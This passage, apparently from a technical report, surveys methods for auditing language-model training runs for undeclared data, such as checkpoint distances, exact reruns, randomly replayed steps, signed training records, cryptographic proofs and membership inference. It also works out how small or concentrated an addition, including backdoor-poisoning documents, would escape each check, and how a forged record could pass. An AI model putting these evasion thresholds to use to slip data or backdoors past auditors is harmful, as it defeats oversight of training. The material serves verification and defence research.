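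The same *λ* can also stand for very different amounts of text. For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, Choi and colleagues found that *λ* was still only about 0.05 for complete data with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. They conclude that developers could save checkpoints less often without preventing auditors from detecting skipped data. But 5,000 steps of Pythia's training cover about 10 billion tokens, and 5% of that is about 500 million. An auditor who relied on *λ* alone could not rule out a substitution of that size, which is more than the 455 million tokens that Yang and colleagues used to teach a model about 265 books. Saving checkpoints closer together would reduce the amount in proportion, as long as *λ* did not rise, but the developer would have to do this during training.

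## How small an addition shows up in the weights

Undeclared text changes the weights even if the auditor has never seen it. Choi and colleagues propose looking for that change by measuring how far the weights moved in each training segment, or by rerunning a segment on the declared data and comparing the result with the reported checkpoint.

### How far the weights moved

The auditor measures how far the weights moved over segment *i* by computing the distance between the two checkpoints, ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights. This involves no training, so the auditor can do it for every segment and look for one in which the weights moved further than in its neighbours.

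Training on extra text usually takes extra gradient steps. If every step moved the weights in the same direction, 5% more steps would move them 5% farther from their starting point. If the directions were unrelated, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so 5% more steps would add only about 2.5%. Real training probably falls somewhere in between, although unfamiliar text may move the weights farther per step.

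The auditor has to detect this increase in a distance that also changes for other reasons. Around the middle of the GPT-2 run, the learning rate dropped by roughly 15% from one segment to the next, which alone could change the distance by more than a 5% addition would. The auditor therefore has to compare each segment with a smooth trend. Choi and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how large a departure from that trend should raise an alarm.

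The comparison also fails if every segment contains undeclared text, because the whole curve then shifts and no segment stands out. They therefore recommend rerunning a few randomly chosen segments even when the plot looks normal.

### Rerunning a segment

To rerun a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, along with any running averages the training program keeps, and trains on the declared documents in the declared order. If the rerun ends at weights *Ŵ*ᵢ, the *reproduction error* is

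error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

The error is the distance between the rerun and the reported checkpoint, divided by the average distance the two runs moved from their common starting point. Dividing by that average keeps the error from depending on how far a segment moved. Suppose the reported weights moved 10 units, the rerun moved 10.2, and they ended 1.01 units apart. The error is 1.01/10.1, or 0.1. It would be zero if they ended at the same point, and about 1.4 if they had moved equally far at right angles.

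The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance *ε*. Choi and colleagues call a segment (*ε*, *δ*)-reproducible if a rerun's error is below *ε* with probability greater than 1 − *δ*. The test rejects an honest segment that meets this condition with probability below *δ*.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

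GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums among thousands of parallel units. The order of addition can change the rounded result, and it depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and sometimes the timing of the calculation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe other causes of numerical differences. For example, some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each part, and some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these differences carry forward and can grow.

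In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared training runs of a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The runs started from identical weights, used identical batches in the same order, and did most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. Their losses already differed at the first step. On web text, the median difference over 200 steps was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. In another experiment, two matching runs diverged as soon as one changed the number of GPUs, while repeated runs on a single GPU matched exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how two runs that differ only in effects this small eventually produce meaningfully different models.

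An auditor cannot set *ε* below the error that such noise produces in honest reruns, and so cannot detect an addition whose effect is smaller than that error. The size of the error depends on the equipment. Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments on four GPUs of one type, and an auditor with different chips should expect a larger error. Newer number formats may also increase it. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, the switch changed 18 times as many predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with the more common 16-bit ones.

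### The smallest additions tested

Choi and colleagues tried both checks on the GPT-2 runs whose undeclared text had escaped the memorization test. In one segment, these runs had either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more text in the form of code. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, they added 1/32 more text of the same kind to the first, 72nd or 143rd of its 143 segments.

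A GPT-2 segment holds about 491.5 million tokens, and a Pythia segment about 2.1 billion (300 billion tokens divided by 143 segments).

| Run | Added to one segment | Tokens added | Steps' worth of text | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50%, same kind | 246 million | 500 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 | 5%, code | 24.6 million | 50 | 0.28% |
| Pythia 70M | 3.1%, same kind | 66 million | 31 | 0.02% |

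In the GPT-2 run, both additions produced a visible spike in the plot of distances. When the team reran the affected segments, the results were farther from the reported checkpoints than honest runs were from each other. Rerunning also revealed the Pythia addition, but the team reports a spike in the plot only for the segment in the middle of training.

These are the smallest additions tested, so the detection threshold could be well below them. Nobody appears to have published a curve showing how the reproduction error changes as an addition shrinks towards zero. The three rows do not form one, because the kind of text, the model and the segment length all change between them. The 5% addition was code in a run on web pages, and an equal amount of ordinary web text might have been harder to find. A hazardous branch of biology is also unfamiliar to a model trained on filtered data, but it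 probably resembles the permitted scientific text more than code resembles web pages.

The Pythia addition is the smallest as a share of its segment, but it contains nearly three times as much text as the code added to GPT-2. If detection depends on the share, more text can go undetected in a longer segment. One thirty-second of a 10-billion-token segment would be more than 300 million tokens.

The experiments used four random seeds for GPT-2 and five for Pythia, which is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Suppose an auditor reruns an honest segment four times and sets the tolerance at the largest error. A fifth honest rerun has a one in five chance of exceeding it, because any of the five is equally likely to have the largest error. To reduce this chance to 1% without assuming how the errors are distributed, the auditor needs 99 honest reruns. For one GPT-2 segment, that would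 take as much computing as training the whole model five and a half times. The auditor could do much less computing by combining errors from different segments or assuming that they follow a bell curve, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on those assumptions.

Choi and colleagues concede that both checks can miss a small addition confined to a few segments. Those segments might not stand out in the plot of distances, and an auditor who can rerun only a few segments would probably choose others.

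### What a single distance can hide

Rounding noise moves a rerun away from the reported weights in no particular direction. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any other given direction. If noise alone would put the rerun at a distance *n* from the reported checkpoint, and the undeclared text shifted the reported weights by a distance *a*, the two combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

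*D* = √(*n*² + *a*²)

When *a* is much smaller than *n*, the distance increases by about *a*²/2*n*. If the shift is proportional to the amount of added text, adding a tenth as much text increases the distance by a hundredth as much.

The table below assumes that adding 5% to a GPT-2 segment doubles the distance between the rerun and the reported checkpoint. This doubling is an invented figure, and the other rows are calculated from it using the formula.

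| Addition to the segment | Tokens | Shift compared with noise (*a*/*n*) | Distance compared with an honest rerun (*D*/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.6 million | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 2.5% | 12.3 million | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| 0.5% | 2.5 million | 0.17 | 1.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 million | 0.03 | 1.0006 |

If the audit tolerates distances up to 10% above the typical honest distance, an addition of about 6.5 million tokens would pass. It would shift the weights almost half as far as the noise does. This smaller shift can still matter because it goes in a direction that improves the model's predictions of the added text, while the noise is random.

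These figures may be too pessimistic. Training can amplify small rounding differences over many steps, and it may also amplify the much larger disturbance from an undeclared batch. A small addition early in a segment could then leave the rerun far outside the honest range. Researchers would have to measure the curve to find out.

An auditor who knew the direction of the shift could detect it much more easily. If noise were spread evenly over GPT-2's 124 million dimensions, only about one part in 11,000 of its length would typically lie along any one direction, so even a tiny shift would stand out. But real noise is unlikely to be spread evenly, and the auditor would need the added text, or something like it, to work out the direction.

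A single distance also doesn't show how a difference is distributed among the weights. Suppose a model has a million weights. If each of them differs by 0.001, the Euclidean distance is 1. If 100 of them differ by 0.1 and the rest match exactly, the distance is also 1. Rounding is more likely to produce the first pattern than the second, but the reproduction error is the same for both.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

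Su and colleagues address this problem in OVIG by comparing gradients and looking at the whole range of differences. A gradient lists, for each weight, how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The auditor reruns a stretch of training and calculates two gradients on the same declared batch, one at the rerun's final weights and one at the reported weights. The auditor then finds the difference for each weight and sorts these by size. The 50th percentile shows a typical difference, while the highest percentiles capture large differences in just a few weights. The audit passes only if the differences stay within a separate limit at each of about two dozen percentiles, both in absolute size and relative to the gradients.

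Comparing gradients takes into account the direction of a shift in the weights, which distance ignores. For a small shift *δ*, the gradient changes by approximately *Hδ*, where *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another, a shift of the same length changes the gradient 100 times as much. The comparison is therefore most sensitive to changes that affect the declared training task. This could make a backdoor hard to find, because its trigger may never occur in the declared text and the gradient on that text may barely change.

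Su and colleagues set the limits by measuring honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. In each of several settings, they based the limits on the first 100 steps of training and tested them on the next 3,000 honest steps. The highest false-rejection rate was 0.433%, or 13 of the 3,000 steps. They then tripled the limits for use in audits. Even the tripled limits, when set on a collection of mathematics problems, rejected 1.1% of honest stretches of training on general instructions. At that rate, about one in four honest audits of 25 stretches would raise a false alarm. Limits therefore need to come from a setting close to the one being audited.

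The check caught every instance of four kinds of departure from the declared training, including leaving out a tenth of a batch and changing one token of an input. When one token was changed in training a language model with 4 billion weights, the differences after one step were typically about 700 times the limits. Su and colleagues also found that deliberately altered training could pass both the memorization test and a test that compares weights by a single distance.

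This sensitivity may not carry over to pretraining. OVIG is for outsourced post-training, and the attack tests on that language model trained only about 25 million of its weights. Pretraining changes all the weights, usually with a higher learning rate, and could produce much more noise. None of the tests added undeclared documents, so they don't show how small an addition OVIG could detect.

### Training that repeats exactly

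If a developer trains in a way that anyone can repeat exactly, an honest rerun produces the same weights down to the last bit, so the auditor doesn't need to allow for noise. Any difference shows that the run departed from what the developer declared, even if the cause was a single document. An addition that changed no bit of the weights or of the training program's running averages would have taught the model nothing. However, the auditor can detect differences only in the segments it reruns, and it may not pick the affected one.

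Repeating a training run exactly on the same equipment is already practical, though reports differ on how much it slows training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic software for training "with minimal performance overhead". Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a widely used training system. *DASH* (2026) reports a loss of up to 37.9% in throughput and proposes a scheduling method that recovers some of it. Megatron Core does not guarantee exact repetition if the type of chip changes or the GPUs divide the work differently. An auditor would have to use the same type and number of chips as the developer, with the same software.

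Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed this restriction. The company trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The team wanted exact checks partly because earlier ones could miss a backdoor made with only a few documents. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine, and the order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs, so anyone can repeat a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU and get the same bits. They also published a hash for each step, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes, so an auditor can find the first step at which a rerun differs from the reported run.

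But training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software. To limit the slowdown, they used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and the final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run with 16-bit numbers. A developer whose training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars probably wouldn't accept a fivefold slowdown.

Rhyner and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown considerably. Their method uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a GPU can often add up their products without rounding, in which case the order makes no difference. The software checks whether each result avoided rounding and recalculates the others exactly. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips after 200 steps, and changing the number of AMD GPUs during a run didn't affect the weights. With larger inputs, each step took 12% to 61%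 longer than in ordinary 4-bit training but was still at least as fast as in 16-bit training. With smaller inputs, each step took up to 77% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training.

These tests used at most four GPUs, and the comparison between AMD and NVIDIA covered only about 820,000 tokens. No one has yet shown that the method works with similar overhead on thousands of chips over trillions of tokens. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so an auditor cannot use it to check a model already trained with ordinary software.

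## Replaying randomly chosen training steps

Repeating training exactly removes the noise from a rerun but doesn't reduce the compute it needs, so the auditor still has to pick a few parts of training at random, and these may not include an affected one.

### The chance of picking an affected part

Suppose a run has *m* segments, *s* of them contain undeclared text, and the auditor reruns *q* at random. If C(*m*, *q*) is the number of ways to choose *q* segments out of *m*, then C(*m* − *s*, *q*) of those choices miss every affected segment. The chance of picking at least one affected segment is

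1 − C(*m* − *s*, *q*) / C(*m*, *q*)

The GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues has 18 segments. Rerunning two of them, chosen at random, takes a ninth of the computing that the whole run took. If one segment is affected, the two reruns have an 11% chance of including it. If three are affected, the chance of including at least one is 31%.

The auditor could instead replay single steps, choosing each one independently with probability *p*. If *k* steps contain undeclared text, the chance of replaying at least one of them is

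1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Affected steps (*k*) | Chance if the auditor replays 1% of steps | Chance if the auditor replays 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If 250 affected steps all lie in one GPT-2 segment, replaying a randomly chosen 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Rerunning two segments has an 11% chance and takes eleven times as much computing. But when only one step is affected, each method's chance of including it equals the share of the run it covers, so rerunning two segments is more likely to include it.

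### Missed deviations and honest errors

Both formulas hold only if the auditor recognizes every deviation it reruns. If it recognizes only half, *p* is effectively halved, and the chance of catching 250 affected steps with 1% replay falls from 92% to 71%.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how often spot checks fail in practice, using small networks (at most about 500,000 weights). In one experiment, a simulated cheat skipped the last tenth of training and recorded the same weights for every missing step. The auditor reran ten random segments of 50 steps each. By the usual reasoning, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of such runs should pass. Between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network.

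For the type with the highest rate, 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the auditor's ten segments came from the skipped part. In the other, the auditor picked an affected segment, but its first 35 steps were genuine, and its reproduction error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65 set to allow for noise in honest reruns.

If a tenth of a run's training is missing, replaying 29 segments would give a 95% chance of catching it, which takes little compute for networks this small. A single altered segment is much harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a segment altered to plant a backdoor, and calculate that ten reruns would include it only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

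Honest runs can also fail an audit, because faulty chips silently corrupt some calculations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that this would happen between 100 and 1,000 times in a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Suppose each error corrupts the result of a different step, and an auditor replays 1% of the steps and requires an exact match. With 100 errors, an honest run has a 63% chance of failing at least one replay, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to fail. The auditor would have to tolerate a few failures, so more steps would have to be affected before the audit raised an alarm.

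### A record of every step

Replaying a single step from ordinary checkpoints can take a lot of computation. To replay step 12,345, an auditor needs the weights from just before it. If the last checkpoint is from step 12,000, the auditor has to rerun 344 other steps first. Saving the weights at every step would avoid this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 100 copies of a model with 405 billion weights would fill 81 terabytes.

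In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma avoid storing most of these copies by having the developer's own machines replay a step soon after first running it. A recording program runs alongside the training program. For each step, it makes short fingerprints of the batch of text and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The optimizer state is the set of running averages that the training program uses to calculate each update.

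The recording program decides only then whether to replay the step. It bases the decision on a random-looking number that it calculates from the new fingerprints, the earlier records and a secret that changes after each use. The developer therefore cannot know in advance which steps will be replayed, or try several versions of a record until one avoids being replayed. If the program decides to replay the step, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, runs the declared update on the recorded batch, and compares the results.

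Nguyen and colleagues point out that revealing a fixed number of picks during training leaves the rest of the run unchecked once the last pick is known. Liu and Sharma's system avoids this by giving every step the same independent chance of replay, so any remaining step could still be checked.

Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a single-use key. Changing or removing a record would break the chain. The weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so the developer can't train on something else between recorded steps. Undeclared text therefore has to go either into a recorded batch, where it leaves a fingerprint, or into a step whose result does not follow from its record, which a replay can reveal.

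### How the fingerprints work

The recording program's fingerprints must be quick enough to compute at every step, but they must also reveal small changes. Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed matrix *Q* that has far fewer columns than rows. If *δ* is the difference between two versions of one row of weights, the row's fingerprint stays the same only when *δQ* = 0. They prove that for this to happen, more weights in the row must change than *Q* has columns. If *Q* has 100 columns, for example, any change to 100 or fewer weights in a row will change the fingerprint.

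A change to more weights could in principle leave the fingerprint unaltered. Each replay therefore also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to catch a change that affects many weights. The proven protection against a deliberately constructed change is still weak. In a model with 100 million weights, one such change confined to a single row might have less than a one in a million chance of detection.

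Undeclared text in an ordinary training step is much easier to catch, because it also changes the running averages in the optimizer state, which a replay compares in full. The chance of escaping detection is then provably at most 1 − *p* per affected step, which gives the same formula as before.

Liu and Sharma also tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint detected every altered model they reported.

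### Searching the record for a document

The record also lets an auditor search for particular text. It holds a hash of every stretch of *L* consecutive tokens in a batch, and the example code sets *L* to 32. An auditor who has a document can hash its 32-token stretches and look for them in the record. Liu and Sharma call this search a membership query, and a match is evidence that the developer trained on the passage. An exclusion query checks that a passage does not appear.

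An auditor with the complete declared data could also hash all of the declared text and look for recorded hashes that have no match. This would reveal extra text in the recorded batches even if the auditor did not know what to look for. Liu and Sharma's public website already similarly compares records with known text collections and shows how much of the text it can identify.

These searches match only exact stretches of tokens. A reworded passage has different hashes, and Chang and colleagues found that reworded passages can teach a fact about as well as identical copies. A search that doesn't find a document in the record therefore doesn't show that the model never trained on the information in it. Comparing the whole record with the declared data avoids this problem, because the declared data would account for neither the original hazardous text nor a reworded version.

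The training program and the starting weights could also contain hidden text, so the recording program measures the size of the compiled update program, and the auditor receives the full starting weights. There is little to hide if training starts from random weights, but if it starts from an existing model, the record does not cover what that model learned earlier.

### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of the steps. For the largest, with 2.02 billion weights split between two GPUs, each step took at most 19% longer than usual and training used at most 11% more memory. They averaged these measurements over 100 million tokens, so they have not shown the overhead of a full pretraining run on thousands of chips. The system performed best when the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, because it could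 do some of its copying during those exchanges.

To test detection, they added undeclared text, removed declared text, or substituted one for the other. The detection rates almost exactly matched the theory's predictions. They report near-certain detection of all three kinds of change across the range of doses that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Unlike the memorization test, a method that saved complete training states for later replay could also detect the additions, but it slowed training much more.

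Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over training, which explains much of the success. If each of the 250 backdoor documents falls in a different step, replaying 1% of steps has a 92% chance of including at least one. Reaching 99% would take 459 affected steps.

An auditor is less likely to find the same text if it is concentrated in fewer training steps. The four fully poisoned batches in Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiment affected only four steps, so an auditor who replayed 1% of steps would have had a 4% chance of catching at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to replay about 53% of all steps.

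The detection threshold of random replay is therefore measured in training steps. An auditor can convert it to documents or tokens only by assuming how the undeclared text is distributed across those steps.

### Trusting the recording program

The developer has to run the recording program during training. An auditor who receives only a finished model and its stored checkpoints cannot use this method, because nobody can create a trustworthy record of each step afterwards. A regulator who wants these records has to ask for them before training starts.

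The auditor must also trust a program that runs on the developer's machines. The fast version, which Liu and Sharma used to measure the overheads, hides its secret keys inside deliberately scrambled code. This is secure only if the developer cannot extract the keys, alter the program or imitate it. A developer who could do any of these could sign a false record, and replaying more steps would not help.

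Liu and Sharma tested the seal by giving an AI coding agent a copy of the software and asking it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared text. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. A large developer could devote far more time and expertise, so the result is only weak evidence that the seal would stop one.

### What cryptographic proofs can replace

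A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust a sealed program. It lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private information used in it. A developer could first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights or data without revealing them, and then prove that it had updated the model as declared. Liu and Sharma describe a slower version of their system that uses such proofs instead of the scrambled code.

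The proofs take a lot of computing to create but are quick to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves single fine-tuning steps for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights. A proof takes two to four minutes on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps one after another would take 25 to 52 days. The system covers only LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving a pretraining step, which changes every weight, would be harder.

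*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes another LoRA system, which takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into a single certificate that an auditor can check in under 200 milliseconds. The certificate proves that the developer started from a public model and followed the declared procedure on data it had committed to. The developer could not produce a valid certificate if the fine-tuning included undeclared text, but the certificate does not cover the public model's pretraining.

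*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training steps by proving the finished model's loss instead. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the checkpoint's loss on that text. For 512 tokens, the estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of measurements of separate operations, not timings of a complete proof.

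The proof does not cover training, so the computation it requires does not depend on the length of training, and it cannot show which documents the developer used. An auditor could use it to measure the model's loss on a suspicious document without access to the weights, but would still have to decide whether a low loss meant that the model had trained on the document.

### A proposal for proving pretraining

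Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the scheme that comes closest to what an auditor of pretraining would want. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure before training, and publish fingerprints of intermediate calculations at every step. The auditor would install a device to record the traffic between machines, so that the developer could not report calculations that never took place. The auditor would then pick steps at random and ask for proofs that those steps followed the declared procedure.

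They estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2% to 10%, mainly because training would have to be exactly reproducible. Proving one complete training step of a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. They therefore suggest proving only ten complete steps in a run of 100,000, along with thousands of much smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total. If 250 steps were affected, the ten complete proofs would have only a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them.

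A check that looked only for undeclared data would take less computation. The auditor would pick random positions in the recorded training input and ask the developer to show that the committed dataset contains the text at those positions. If the developer trained on *α* times as much data as it declared, *Q* checks would detect the extra data with probability 1 − *α*^(−*Q*). Detecting an extra 10% with 99% probability would take 49 checks. But the 250 backdoor documents would make up about 0.005% of the text in the GPT-2 run, and detecting them with the same probability would take about 97,000 checks.

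All of these figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight. Nobody has yet done this for a language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and they say failure would force them to redesign the whole scheme. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

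The proposal would also let a developer prove a claim about the content of its declared data, such as that a public classifier flags less than a given share of it as hazardous. The proof would depend on the classifier's accuracy. It would also rely on a random sample of the data, which would probably contain none of a few hundred hazardous documents scattered among billions.

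## Testing for hazardous documents the auditor already holds

An auditor may already have copies of hazardous documents that a developer claims to have excluded, such as published papers from a restricted field. The auditor can then test a checkpoint for each one by *membership inference*, which means using a model's outputs or weights to judge whether a particular document was in its training data. This requires no recording program during training, unlike random replay, and it works on documents the developer never declared, unlike the memorization test.

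Researchers usually measure such a test by its AUC, the chance that the test scores a random document from the training data above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a good AUC can still be of little use to an auditor who can accept very few false alarms.

### What a single loss reveals

The simplest test treats a low loss as a sign that the model trained on the document. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried this and four more elaborate tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, using passages of up to 200 words. On a mixture of all the sources in the training data, the loss test reached an AUC of only 0.513 for the largest model. The best test, which subtracts the document's loss under a separately trained model, reached 0.558. Computer code was the main exception,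 with AUCs up to about 0.72.

They give two main reasons for these results. The models saw a huge amount of text, most of it only about once, so each document left little trace. Unseen documents also share a lot of wording with the training data. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in unseen medical papers also appeared somewhere in the training text.

Earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them used articles from before a model's cut-off date as the trained-on documents and later articles as the unseen ones. A test can tell these apart by their dates and topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite a classifier that only counts words, without using the model. On one such set of articles, the classifier identified 94.7% of the trained-on ones with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

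Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a checkpoint partway through training and comparing text the model had already seen with text it would see later. The developer had shuffled the data, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. None of six published tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, most identified about 1% of the trained-on documents, which is no better than guessing.

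### Comparing models trained with and without the document

A document's loss depends mostly on how hard it is to predict. The *likelihood-ratio attack* corrects for this with reference models, which are built like the model under test. The tester trains each one on a random half of a large pool of documents, so about half of the reference models have seen any given document. If *ℓ* is the document's loss in the model under test, its score is

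Λ = *p*ᵢₙ(*ℓ*) / *p*ₒᵤₜ(*ℓ*)

Here *p*ᵢₙ is a bell curve fitted to the document's losses in the reference models that trained on it, and *p*ₒᵤₜ is a bell curve fitted to its losses in those that did not. Suppose the losses average 3.10 in the first group and 3.13 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both. If the loss in the model under test is 3.08, the score is about 1.5. An auditor who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model trained on the document at 60%.

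In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to test how well this works. In their main experiment, they trained models of different sizes on a single pass through about 20 tokens of web text per weight, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

| Weights in the model | AUC |
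|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

They had expected similar results at every size because the data grew in proportion to the model, and they have no settled explanation for the drops. The AUC for a much larger model is therefore unclear. More reference models would probably not help much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

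Repetition made documents easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Documents seen late in training were also easier to detect than those seen earlier.

Even among the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Half of the documents tested had been in the training data, but the share on an auditor's list might be much smaller. If the developer had trained on only 1% of the listed documents, about one in 40 of those with equally high scores would have been in the training data.

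Computing is a further obstacle, because training a full set of 128 reference models takes 128 times as much of it as training the original model. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this kind of calibration as unavailable at pretraining scale. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) adapts such attacks to work with only a few reference models, but for a frontier model, each of those would still require a very large training run.

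### Texts inserted a known number of times

The best evidence on how learning relates to detection comes from *HUBBLE*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a second model on the same data with extra texts inserted.

The inserted texts included 1,000-character passages from books, court records, chat logs, questions from public tests, and biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and identification number. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some of the smaller collections used fewer different counts. They removed web pages that already contained the longer texts. The copies totaled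 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger training set.

The texts that appeared zero times serve as controls. They were chosen at random, so they don't differ from the others in date or subject. Wei and colleagues ran four tests that didn't require reference models. The table gives the AUC of Min-K%++, which focuses on the tokens hardest for the model to predict and was generally the best of the four. All of these models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

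| Inserted text and model size | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1 billion | 0.513 | 0.530 | 0.605 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Book passages, 8 billion | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Biographies, 1 billion | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, 8 billion | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Test questions, 1 billion | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.681 | 0.887 | 0.996 |
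| Test questions, 8 billion | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

The larger model's small drop between 64 and 256 copies occurs only in this test. The simple loss test reached 1.0 in all three cases.

Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on the standard model with 8 billion weights, which had trained on none of these texts. The AUCs should all have been 0.5, but they ranged from 0.450 to 0.545, so a figure such as 0.53 in the table may be due to chance. For the one-copy texts, Min-K%++ had AUCs of 0.500 to 0.517 on the standard model, compared with 0.545 to 0.580 on the model trained on them. A single copy therefore probably leaves a real but very weak trace in the larger model.

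What the models learned also depended on the number of copies. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question and its answer raised average accuracy on three of the inserted tests. With four copies, models began to assign a higher probability to the sentence they were trained on than to a paraphrase of it. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-weight model almost always supplied a missing detail from a biography when the prompt contained the surrounding text, but it was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name.

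Sixteen exposures is far fewer than the 100 or more that smaller models needed to learn a fact in other experiments. This model's larger size may explain part of the difference, but the test was also easier because the prompt repeated so much of the original text.

The model trained on 500 billion tokens learned less from the same number of copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the whole training set. This supports the view that facts need a minimum frequency more than the view that they need a fixed number of copies. Even so, on heavily repeated biographies, the 500-billion-token model picked the right email address out of 15 similar ones 86% of the time.

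Learning and detection thus improved together when the copies were identical. At 16 copies, an auditor with the exact text could have tested for it fairly well. But if a developer trained a model on many different documents, once each, the model would contain very little evidence of any one of them, though it might learn a good deal from them all.

### Adding up weak evidence

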